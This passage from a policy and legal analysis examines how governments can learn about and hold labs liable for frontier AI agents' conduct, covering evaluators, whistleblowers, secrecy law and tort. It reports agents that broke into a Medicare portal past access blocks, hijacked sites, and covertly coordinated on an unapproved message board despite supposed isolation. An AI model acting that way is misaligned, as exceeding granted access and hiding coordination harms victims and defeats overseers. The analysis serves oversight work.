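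Pre-release testing has a more basic limit, because it covers only models intended for release. OpenAI did not intend to release the model that entered the Medicare portal, so it might never have offered it to an institute. Even if it had, officials would have learned about the model's hacking ability from a test, but not about its actions on 18 June.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a laboratory for a long period and can examine models while staff are still training and using them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that frontier developers accept such evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for the others. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI.

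Both pledges are voluntary, as is the White House Accord's promise of an outside auditor. California's law requires a large developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors, but does not require it to use any.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, showed the value of inside access when it investigated the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. In August 2026 it reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had believed were isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved. Nobody could have learned this from outside the company. But METR was investigating an attack that everyone already knew about. An embedded evaluator would have to notice one bad run among billions. No person can read that many records, so she would need automatic searches and permission to set them up herself.

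An evaluator's contract determines whether the government learns what she finds. If she may speak only to the laboratory's board, her work informs the laboratory but not the regulator. A pledge meant to help governments would let her report a serious danger to them without asking the company first. It would also protect her from dismissal for doing so, because an evaluator whom the laboratory can easily dismiss has a reason to soften her findings.

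### Employees who speak up

Employees can report what a company has left out. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured them, but that denial does not directly address the accusation about executives.

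In California, a frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also may not use a contract to prevent such disclosures. If an employee shows that her disclosure contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report through it.

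The protection is narrow. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who comes across a strange log entry does not qualify. The danger they report must be catastrophic, which excludes a hijacked wiki, and the protection does not extend to disclosures to journalists or foreign governments. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law when they report violations, which might help someone who reported a break-in to the authorities as a crime.

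New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. The EU's general whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act, but much internal research lies outside the Act, so an employee concerned about that research may have no breach to report.

### Chips and data centres

Training a frontier model takes so many chips that a government can estimate which companies are able to do it, and how quickly, if it knows where the chips are. If a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, a developer with 100,000 of them performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second. It would reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 10,000 chips it would need about 290 days.

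Sellers' records, export licences, electricity connections and satellite photographs help governments locate a laboratory's chips. Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report large computing clusters and their locations, and American officials lost this most direct source when the order was revoked. If a developer spreads its work over rented machines in several countries, the cloud companies know more about it than any one government does.

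These signals show the size of a project and little else. The same chips might be training a new model or answering customers' questions. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was working on a single question about skin medicines, and it would have used too little computing power to stand out from everything else OpenAI was running. Monitoring chips can help a government find a laboratory that has told nobody about its work, but the government still has to ask what the laboratory is doing.

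### Spies, victims and other governments

Intelligence agencies can intercept messages and recruit sources. They matter most for learning about laboratories in rival states, which are unlikely to send reports to a foreign government. A government has less freedom to use them against its own companies. American rules, for example, restrict spying on "United States persons", a term that includes companies incorporated in the country. Australia could in theory spy on a laboratory in California, but it would risk a quarrel with an ally for information it might not be able to use openly.

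The victim may notice the intrusion first, as Hugging Face did in July. In *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru objects to OpenAI calling the episode a "partnership" when Hugging Face had discovered the attack on its own. But a victim usually knows only that somebody has broken in, and needs the laboratory to connect the break-in with a particular model.

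Services Australia did not notice the agent, even though it got past repeated access blocks and wrote files to an internal server, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. Auditors had already found in 2024 that the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents were only "partly effective", Information Age reported. Better monitoring in Canberra might have shortened the 54 days during which OpenAI did not know about the incident, which no American reporting deadline could have done. But it is unreasonable to expect every hospital and statistics office in the world to detect what a frontier developer missed on its own machines.

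Governments also warn one another and the public. In June 2026, cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, published advice on AI-driven threats. Their recommendations, as listed by Cyber Daily, include repairing software faster and isolating systems that do not need to be exposed. It is easy to put off acting on general warnings like these. Australia's rapid review gave its agencies much the same advice about isolation in November, after the intrusion.

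A specific warning has more effect than a general one, including in law. If Australia tells the United States that a named laboratory's AI agents are breaking into Australian hospitals, American officials can no longer claim they did not know. An affected state has no power to inspect the laboratory, but it can tell the home state what is happening, preferably in writing and with the evidence attached.

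### Do reporting duties discourage companies from looking?

The duty to report begins when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that never searches its records never misses a reporting deadline. One that searches carefully may find dozens of intrusions and have to report them all, so lawyers might advise a company to search less.

OpenAI's experience may make cautious lawyers at other laboratories wary of reviewing old runs. Nobody is known to have ordered OpenAI to review its own. After it did so and told the victims, it faced a parliamentary hearing, had to apologize publicly, and heard Toby Walsh demand that Australia prosecute it. OpenAI brought much of this on itself by waiting 30 days and writing to the wrong inbox, but other laboratories' lawyers may blame only the decision to search.

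The usual way to encourage reporting is to protect companies that report promptly. The Australian review recommended exploring protections "analogous to existing Limited Use protections", according to Bot Mutiny. Under those existing rules, regulators generally cannot punish a company using what it tells the cyber authorities about an incident, but they can act on the same facts if they learn them elsewhere. HeadTopics expects companies that report on time to receive some protection from penalties, though Piper Alderman notes that the government's announcement did not address limited use.

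Experience with pollution suggests that reducing penalties for self-reporting helps less than one might hope. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces fines for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared those disclosures with violations uncovered by the agency's own enforcement, and found that the typical self-reported violation was relatively minor. Companies may report late paperwork under such a scheme while concealing leaks. An AI developer could similarly report harmless escapes and avoid looking closely at its most valuable project.

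Protection therefore needs to be paired with a duty to search. A regulator could require developers to keep complete records of what their agents do online, search them at fixed intervals and let an outsider repeat some of the searches. Failing to search would then be a violation in itself, and the lawyers' advice would change. The "failure to prevent" offence that Australia is considering might have a similar effect, because it would apply to a company that did not take reasonable steps to prevent harm by its model. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, has said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

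With those additions, the case for mandatory reporting is good. Without a reporting duty, a company that finds an intrusion can choose to tell nobody, and fear of embarrassment discourages companies from looking for intrusions whether or not the law requires a report. Legislators should, however, give the protection only to companies that report quickly. Under a 72-hour rule, OpenAI would have had to report by 14 August to keep its protection, and it sent the email well after that.

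## Classified projects and secrecy

Reporting rules are written for developers who are free to report, and an engineer on a classified project may not be. She may commit a crime if she tells an ordinary regulator that her AI agent has escaped, because the regulator's staff are not cleared to know about the project. State secrecy can therefore keep officials from getting the warnings they rely on. It can also hide what officials already knew, which is often what an affected state most needs to prove.

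### Who knows about a secret project

Suppose a laboratory in state A builds an agent that can enter hospital networks. The laboratory may keep the agent secret to protect its methods from competitors. A regulator, court or legislature with the right powers can override this commercial secrecy. OpenAI's silence about the Medicare intrusion between mid-August and 10 September was commercial secrecy.

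The agent may instead be a government project that A's defence ministry pays for and directs inside the company. The project's engineers need security clearances, or official permission to see secret information, and the ministry decides who else may know about it, possibly excluding some of the company's own directors. If the agent attacked a hospital, the ministry could hardly claim ignorance, and the ministry's instructions might make the attack A's own conduct.

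The state may order a laboratory to keep an agent secret only after the laboratory has built it with its own money. The order is evidence that officials knew enough to worry, but it does not put them in charge of the work. The company may carry on much as before, while outsiders who might have objected no longer hear about it.

| Who might know | Commercial secrecy | Government project inside a company | Private project the state has silenced |
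|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | What the company reports, or officials obtain by testing | The sponsoring agency knows most; other ministries may know nothing | The agency behind the order knows what the company showed it |
| Legislature | Can summon the company's executives | A few committees, in closed session | Often only the number of orders |
| Courts | Can order the company to produce documents | The government may withhold the evidence | Can hear a claim for compensation |
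| Regulators | Whatever the law makes the company report | Only cleared staff, if any | The company may need permission to speak to them |
| Allies | What the company tells them | What A chooses to share | What A chooses to share |
| Public | Announcements, leaks and victims' accounts | Leaks and redacted contracts | Very little |

A regulator or a parliament can hold a company to account for a commercial secret. For a government project, the committees that control the ministry's budget and the ministry's internal inspectors do most of the oversight. Once a state has ordered a private project to be kept secret, the agency that gave the order may be the only body able to question the company, and nobody outside the agency is well placed to scrutinize it.

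### Patent secrecy orders

The United States has several legal tools for keeping technology secret. Congress wrote none of them for AI, and most are poorly suited to AI models built by private laboratories.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can silence an inventor who applies for a patent. The procedure has four steps:

1. The patent office screens new applications and shows sensitive ones to the defence agencies.
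2. An agency decides that publication would be "detrimental to national security".
3. The patent office withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention.
4. The agency reviews the order each year and may have it renewed. The encyclopedia article *Invention Secrecy Act* notes that yearly renewal is unnecessary during a declared war or national emergency.

The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation, but can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years for disclosing the invention.

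These orders reach private work. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) counted 132 new orders in the 2017 fiscal year, including 39 on private inventors whose work the government had no property interest in. By the end of September 2018, 5,792 orders were in effect. The Federation notes that the government has not released its current criteria, so the public cannot tell how far the practice extends. Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* lists cyber security and encryption among the sensitive fields, so a new way of training agents to break into networks could well be subject to an order.

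A patent secrecy order applies only to a patent application, so the patent office cannot impose one on a laboratory that keeps its training methods as trade secrets instead of trying to patent them. An order also does not make the invention safer, because it forbids disclosure but lets the inventor keep experimenting in private.

### Information that is secret from its creation

The US Atomic Energy Act treats data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, and on making the material for them, as "restricted data" unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted even if no official has stamped the document or knows that it exists.

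In 1979 the US Department of Energy went to court under nuclear secrecy law to stop *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had worked out roughly how the bomb functions from public sources and interviews. In March Judge Robert Warren temporarily forbade publication because he feared that wrongly ruling for the magazine might contribute to nuclear war. In September a newspaper printed a letter by another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, with much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article that autumn. No appeals court ever decided whether the government can keep information secret when a private citizen has worked it out independently.

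An AI model could revive that question. If a laboratory's model worked out an unpublished bomb design while helping physicists, government lawyers would argue that the design was restricted data as soon as it appeared on the screen. They might also argue that the model's weights now contained restricted data, a claim no court has considered. The Act covers only nuclear matters, so it would not apply to an AI agent that breaks into hospitals' computer systems. Congress would have to pass a new law to make dangerous AI research secret from the moment it is created. That law would have to define the research it covers much more precisely than "dangerous", since the same research helps security companies protect hospitals.

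### Special access programmes

Most American secrets fall under ordinary classification, which is governed by an executive order that President Barack Obama signed in 2009. The order lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, or had it produced. A model that a laboratory builds for its own customers meets none of these conditions, but a version it builds for the Pentagon can meet all three.

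A special access programme adds stricter limits to ordinary classification. Only people on an approved list may know about it, so an officer with a top-secret clearance can work in the next room and have no right to ask. Congress still hears of such programmes in the defence department, in this way:

- The department notifies the defence committees of a new programme and must then wait 30 days before starting it.
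- It sends the committees a report on its programmes every year.
- If the Secretary of Defense decides that some details are too sensitive for the report, he may give them only to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee.

In the last case, the handful of legislators who oversee the programme may have no expert to consult on whether an agent's test machines are properly isolated.

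The government cannot force a laboratory into a special access programme. A laboratory joins by signing a contract and accepting secret information, and the programme's rules then cover the work it does under that contract. A company can therefore have a public chatbot and a secret military agent that share most of their code.

An official finding about a private model can also be secret even when the model is not. In its June 2026 order, the White House told agencies to share the results of their classified hacking test with developers "as appropriate". Suppose the National Security Agency finds that an unreleased model can shut down hospital equipment, and tells two laboratory employees who have security clearances. Those employees may be unable to explain to their colleagues why the next test should stop, and they could not email the finding to officials in Canberra.

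Officials cannot use any of these instruments to declare a finished private model secret. That may help explain why the Commerce Department used export controls against Claude Fable 5 in June. The department's letter cut off access to the model, but Anthropic could still complain about the letter on its website.

### State secrets in court

The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit. The Supreme Court set out the procedure in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a suit by the widows of three civilian engineers who died when a bomber carrying secret equipment crashed. The widows had asked for the accident report. Under the procedure, the head of the department concerned must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. The judge then decides, if possible without reading the document, whether disclosure would create a reasonable danger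 to national security. The Court accepted the claim in *Reynolds*. When the report became public decades later, the families said it contained evidence of negligence and no military secrets, but the courts let the original result stand.

The government can invoke the state secrets privilege over information about a private laboratory's model, because it may intervene in lawsuits between private parties. An injured patient who sued a laboratory might need its AI agent's logs, and the government could object if they would expose classified work. The lawsuit would continue if the patient could prove her case some other way, but otherwise the court may dismiss it. In 2010 a federal appeals court voted six to five to dismiss a lawsuit against Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, by five foreigners who said it had helped the CIA fly them to places where they were tortured. The majority thought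 the case could not be tried without exposing secrets.

### One model, two legal positions

The European Union's AI Act does not cover AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private company.

Suppose a laboratory sells a general-purpose model in Europe, where the Commission can supervise it. A defence ministry in a member state then buys a copy, has the laboratory remove some of the safeguards, and builds it into a system for finding weaknesses in enemy networks. The EU's AI Act does not cover the ministry's system. If that system gets into a civilian hospital's network, the Commission cannot inspect it or switch it off, even though the Commission may know the public version well.

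The exemption covers AI systems, meaning finished applications, and the Act does not expressly extend it to general-purpose models. The Commission could argue that the laboratory is still responsible under the Act for the model it sells to everyone else. That argument would be weaker for a version supplied only to the ministry. If the police later use the ministry's system for ordinary criminal investigations, the Act then applies to it, because its purpose is no longer exclusively military.

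The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in 2024. The convention does not cover national defence. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though these must still comply with international law, including human rights law. An intelligence service that used a model to read citizens' messages would therefore still have human rights obligations, but the convention would add little to them.

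Neither exemption releases a state from its duties under other rules. If customary law requires states to prevent serious harm to their neighbours, a defence ministry has to take reasonable care with its AI agent even when no civilian regulator is allowed to inspect it.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no system for verifying compliance. It joined the treaty in 1975 and was one of the three governments that kept its official texts. By then it had founded Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories whose official purpose was to develop vaccines and medicines for civilians. Some of them did this work, but the defence ministry also had Biopreparat's scientists turn diseases such as plague and smallpox into weapons. The network eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

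Other governments had reason to suspect that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody a right to inspect. A suspicious member could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. From 1987 members exchanged yearly declarations about their laboratories, but the Soviet declarations left out the weapons programme.

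In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. The British and American governments confronted Moscow privately in 1990, and in January 1991 their experts visited four of the sites. Their hosts denied everything and restricted what they could see. But according to David Kelly, one of the British inspectors, a staff member at an institute in Siberia told him that it worked on smallpox, although it was not one of the two laboratories in the world that were supposed to keep the virus.

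Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the programme in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who had helped deceive the visitors, moved to the United States the same year and told American officials how it worked. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to let one another visit non-military biological sites. The visits ended within a few years, and the Russian defence ministry's own laboratories stayed closed.

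The declarations failed because the government filling them in was itself breaking the treaty. The visits worked better, mainly because Pasechnik had told the inspectors where to go and what to ask. Without his help, they might have toured the four institutes and concluded that these did only pharmaceutical work.

A secret AI project would be harder to recognise than a secret bioweapons programme. Inspectors at Biopreparat could look for oversized fermenters and test chambers, but a military AI agent can run on the same servers as a customer-service chatbot. Inspectors of an AI project would need the agents' logs, the list of tasks the engineers had set, and interviews with staff who did not fear punishment. Exempting military sites would repeat the weakness of the 1992 agreement. Biopreparat was a state body posing as a civilian one, while OpenAI and Google have real civilian businesses,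 so the comparison fits best if a government hides a project inside such a business and tells other countries that the company does only commercial research.

### Classified work by frontier developers

Frontier developers work on classified American networks. Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first to deploy frontier models there, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from eight technology companies, including xAI and Google but not Anthropic, in its classified systems. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was also starting to deploy "military-tuned" frontier models.

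Some terms of the contracts that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed with the Pentagon in July 2025 are public because *The Intercept* sued for them. It obtained more than 400 pages, much of the text blacked out, which Biddle (2026) describes in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Each company agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", and these became the basis of tools now on the department's classified networks. Of the released contracts, only OpenAI's reflects such a deployment.

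One document called for OpenAI to supply models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom decline a request. According to TechRadar's *The Pentagon reportedly asked OpenAI to provide an AI*, OpenAI said the document was an earlier draft and that it had rejected the wording. A Pentagon lawyer had first confirmed the document but later withdrew his confirmation, and the department said no active contract contains the phrase. OpenAI's denial may well be accurate, but the company has not published the full contract, so outsiders cannot check which safeguards the military version kept.

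The administration has also withheld some unclassified rules from the public. On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the government had a finished framework for reviewing new models, as Trump's June order had required. The official would not describe it, and said that the government need not "broadcast" a document merely because it was unclassified, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). The next day, officials briefed a handful of technology companies and told them that the text would stay private, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Other companies had to decide whether to volunteer for the review while knowing almost nothing about it.

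Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, sued four agencies on 1 September to obtain the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the participants. It did not ask for the classified test of hacking ability. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has since declined to produce key documents.

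Members of Congress have also had trouble getting information. On 3 August five Democratic senators wrote to the administration to ask how it decides to limit access to advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They asked for an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. One of them was Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, so the problem was not a lack of clearance. In October two Democratic senators were still asking how far the industry had influenced the unpublished framework, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026).

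CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported on 8 November that its officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office. An informal line of command is especially hard for a committee to trace, because there may be no order or memorandum to request.

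Some legislators want more information about military AI in particular:

- The defence bill that the House of Representatives passed in July would create a programme inside the department to record and analyse AI incidents, including those during development and testing, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.
- A bipartisan Senate bill would add reporting requirements for large AI contractors, as described by Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.
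- The House intelligence committee's bill would pay for more use of frontier models in spying and cyber operations. It would also forbid intelligence agencies to conceal financial information from the committees that oversee them, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*.

The proposed ban on concealment suggests that closed oversight is unreliable, since there would be little need for it if the committees could count on seeing the accounts.

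### What needs to be secret?

Laboratories have reason to fear theft, because a rival who obtained a military AI agent could use it or learn how to defend against it. In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee and charged him with hiding a recording device in a conference room where executives discussed research and dealings with the government, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. No court has tried the case, and Jay Clayton of the Super Intelligence Force did not claim that a foreign state was behind it.

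Test questions and unrepaired software flaws must also be kept secret. If the National Security Agency published its test questions, a developer could train a model to fail them and so escape the "covered" category. In July the White House announced GOLD EAGLE, a clearing house in which companies and agencies share newly discovered software flaws. Publishing those flaws before they were repaired would help attackers.

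The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* reports that defenders of keeping the framework secret cite national security and say the document is still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the tests but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works". His distinction is sound, because an attacker gains nothing from learning which office reviews a model, how long the review takes or how a company can appeal. The government could also publish the framework while it is still changing by dating each version.

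Protect Democracy adds that courts cannot review a decision they cannot identify, and that companies shut out of the programme cannot learn why. Outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack also cannot tell whether the government tests new models for the same behaviour. The complaint presents one side's case in a lawsuit, and its phrase "secret de facto regulatory regime" is accurate only if a nominally voluntary review is compulsory in practice. After the Fable letter, though, a developer might reasonably doubt that it was free to refuse. The five senators also argued that foreign customers may choose a Chinese model if they fear that Washington might cut off an American one without explanation.

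### Inspectors and committees with clearances

Independent inspectors can check the safety of a secret project. Since 1989 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent American agency whose staff hold security clearances, has examined safety at plants that make nuclear weapons. It can enter the plants and read secret documents, and it publishes most of its recommendations without revealing weapon designs. The Secretary of Energy must respond to the recommendations but may reject them. A similar board for military AI could check whether a laboratory isolates its test machines without knowing which foreign network the agent is meant to target. The board would be more useful if it could also stop a test, because an agent can do damage long before a minister responds to a recommendation.

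Closed committees can ask questions that inspectors cannot, such as whether the project should exist at all, but they work badly when their members have no help. In 2003 Senator John D. Rockefeller IV, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, learned of a secret surveillance programme in a briefing he could not discuss with his staff or a lawyer. He could do little more than write to the vice president by hand, saying that he could not properly evaluate the programme, and keep a sealed copy of the letter. A committee that oversees AI agents would need its own engineers with security clearance, and a rule that its members receive incident reports directly instead of waiting for the department to brief them.

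These remedies serve A's own citizens better than they serve state B, because B's legislators do not sit on A's committees. B mainly needs a warning, which A can often give without describing its project. In January 2020 the National Security Agency told Microsoft about a serious flaw in Windows so the company could fix it, and said little about how it had found the flaw. If a classified agent enters a hospital network in B, A's officials could likewise tell the hospital which security flaw to fix and which passwords to change. The hospital could then perform surgery the next morning, although B might never learn whose agent it was and would then have no one to hold responsible.

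## Liability in court: the developer and the government

A patient who finds out whose agent shut down her hospital can go to court. Tort law, the branch of private law under which injured people claim compensation, gives her three possible claims against the developer, based on negligence, product liability and strict liability for dangerous activities. Prosecutors may also be able to charge the developer with a crime. The patient can also sue the government that supervised the developer, but such claims usually fail.

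### Negligence

In a negligence claim, the victim must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of reasonable care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, not only to its customers. Negligence therefore covers internal models as well as released ones. In one of the paper's examples, researchers testing a model ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a flaw in the test environment and damages millions of machines. Van der Merwe and her colleagues think the developer could be liable under existing law.

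Courts often treat breaching a safety statute, or failing to take the industry's usual precautions, as strong evidence of carelessness. Obeying the regulations does not normally prove that a company was careful enough. Every frontier developer has known since July 2026 that agents can get out of a test, so leaving a test machine online and unmonitored would now be hard to defend.

The developer may reply that nobody could have foreseen the injury, which usually defeats a negligence claim. Merely blaming the agent is a weaker defense. Since January 2026, California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care.

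The kind of loss also matters. Negligence law mainly covers injury to people and damage to property, and Services Australia suffered neither when OpenAI's model entered the Medicare statistics portal. Other torts might not help it. In 2003 California's Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim against a former employee who had sent mass emails through its system, because he had not damaged the computers or impaired their operation. A court that followed this decision would probably reject a claim over files that an agent had only read, but a hospital that lost its network for two days would have a much better case.

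### Is an unreleased model a product?

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. It focuses on the product's condition, so the victim may not have to prove that anyone was careless, though van der Merwe and colleagues note that the rules vary considerably between American states. They also report that the few courts to consider whether software is a product have mostly not treated it as one unless it was part of a physical object.

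Someone harmed by a model that a laboratory uses only internally would also have difficulty suing under American product liability law, which generally applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute a product. A laboratory that runs an agent on its own servers for its own use has not distributed it. If the laboratory gives a copy to a testing firm, lawyers could argue about whether that counts as distribution.

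The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a model bill, a draft that any state legislature can adopt. The institute is a non-profit organisation that campaigns for stricter control of AI. Its bill would

- make every frontier model a product and its developer the manufacturer,
- rule out the defence that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly,
- let a victim recover the whole loss from any developer, distributor or deployer that helped cause it, and
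- allow a court to draw conclusions against a developer that fails to produce its test results and logs.

A court deciding whether a model was defective would consider whether a person could realistically have stopped it before it caused harm. An emergency switch would not protect the developer if nobody could have reached it in time.

The bill deals only partly with internal models. It defines a deployer to include someone who operates a model for its own use, which fits a laboratory testing its own agent. But it relies on the state's existing law to decide what makes a product defective, and a developer could argue that this law still requires a sale. One sentence stating that internal use is enough would settle this. The bill might also benefit foreigners, because it covers harm by any developer that regularly does business in the state, wherever the victim lives.

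The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market or enter service after that date. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. They must show a defect and a causal link. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If the technology makes full proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely.

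A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The directive defines putting into service as the first use of a product in the Union in the course of a commercial activity. A company in Paris that uses an unreleased agent for its business arguably puts it into service. If the agent instead runs in California and breaks into a hospital's computer systems in Dublin, its developer would argue that nobody had used it in the Union.

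A directive does not directly bind private companies, so in a country that misses the deadline, a patient would have to rely on the older law against the developer. But she might be able to claim her loss from the government. The EU's Court of Justice first allowed such claims in 1991, in a case where Italy had failed to introduce the wage guarantee that a directive required, and insolvent employers owed their workers wages. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases, so a negligence claim over an unreleased model depends on each country's ordinary law.

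*When Machines Malpractice* (Usback, 2025) explains that Australian federal law typically directs patients' claims against software developers into product liability rather than negligence. But the Australian Consumer Law covers goods that a manufacturer supplies in trade or commerce. OpenAI had not supplied its experimental model to anyone, so a patient injured by such a model would probably have to prove negligence.

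### Strict liability

Courts impose strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify, because few companies develop it and the risks may be unusually large. However, courts seldom add activities to the list.

Courts also ask whether care can make the activity safe. If disconnecting a cable would have prevented an intrusion, the victim has a good negligence claim but a poor argument that the test was abnormally dangerous. An internal model fits the doctrine better than a commercial one in one respect, because the laboratory still controls it, and courts usually refuse to impose strict liability on a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control.

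A second model bill would remove the doubt for disasters. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) describes strict liability for frontier developers whose models cause any of the following in a single event or over 12 months:

- at least 100 deaths,
- serious injury to at least 500 people,
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or
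- at least $1 billion in property damage.

Victims would not have to prove a defect. The institute argues that they cannot be expected to, since only the laboratories have access to the evidence about design and training. Ordinary users and companies that build on someone else's model would be exempt from liability, and a developer could not use a contract to pass the cost on to them.

The threshold would produce some strange results. If an agent killed 100 people, their families would not have to prove fault, but if one of the victims survived, the families of the other 99 might have to. If a two-day failure at one hospital group injured several patients, they might have to prove fault unless a court considered the failure a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

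### Why regulation matters more

Van der Merwe and colleagues consider tort law "important, albeit subsidiary" to regulation, but they think courts have some advantages over regulators. A judge can decide what care was reasonable after seeing what happened, so nobody has to write a rule for every new technology in advance. Companies may also find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. A developer that breaks a safety rule risks having to compensate its victims as well as pay a fine.

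Tort law works badly when the harm is very large or very small. A company worth $50 billion loses no more in a $500 billion disaster than in a $50 billion one, so the threat of damages gives it no further reason to prevent the larger disaster. An intrusion like the one in Australia, on the other hand, may cause no loss that a court will compensate. If thousands of people each lose a small amount, few will think a lawsuit worthwhile, and some may never learn that an AI system was involved.

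Lawsuits are also slow, sometimes taking decades, and most end in a settlement that sets no precedent. Van der Merwe and colleagues would therefore choose regulation over liability if they could have only one. Their preference is even more convincing for internal models, because most victims can't know whom to sue until somebody searches a laboratory's logs. But until legislatures regulate internal testing, negligence law is one of the few laws that cover it.

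### Intent and knowledge in computer crime

Unauthorised access to a computer is a crime in Australia, the United States and many other countries, but the offence usually requires a guilty state of mind. Under section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code, a prosecutor must prove that a person

1. caused unauthorised access to restricted data, or its modification,
2. intended to cause it, and
3. knew that it was unauthorised.

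The maximum penalty is two years in prison. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer, told Information Age in September that AI agents are "a poor fit for offences of this kind". An agent is not a legal person, so it cannot have intent or knowledge in law, and the prosecutor must show that the person or company that deployed it had both. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's staff had asked for spending figures and, according to the company, did not intend a break-in. Engineers who watched an intrusion and let the agent continue would have a much weaker defence.

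Australian law also lets a court find a company at fault because of its culture, for example if it tolerated breaches of the law. Dana McKay, a computing academic at RMIT University, told Information Age that it was "a bit disingenuous" to call the models misaligned, because their developers program them to overcome obstacles. A prosecutor might argue that a company tolerates break-ins if it trains agents to get past obstacles and then puts them online. This argument seems weak, because the culture rules attribute fault to a company when its staff or representatives commit the physical acts of a crime. A court would first have to treat the agent's intrusion as the act of a staff member.

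Nobody has tested these arguments on the Medicare intrusion. When the government announced the intrusion, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said it "definitely does raise questions" about whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A government taskforce was to consider whether to refer it to the police. But government sources thought a breach of the law unlikely, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, which relays a report by Australia's ABC.

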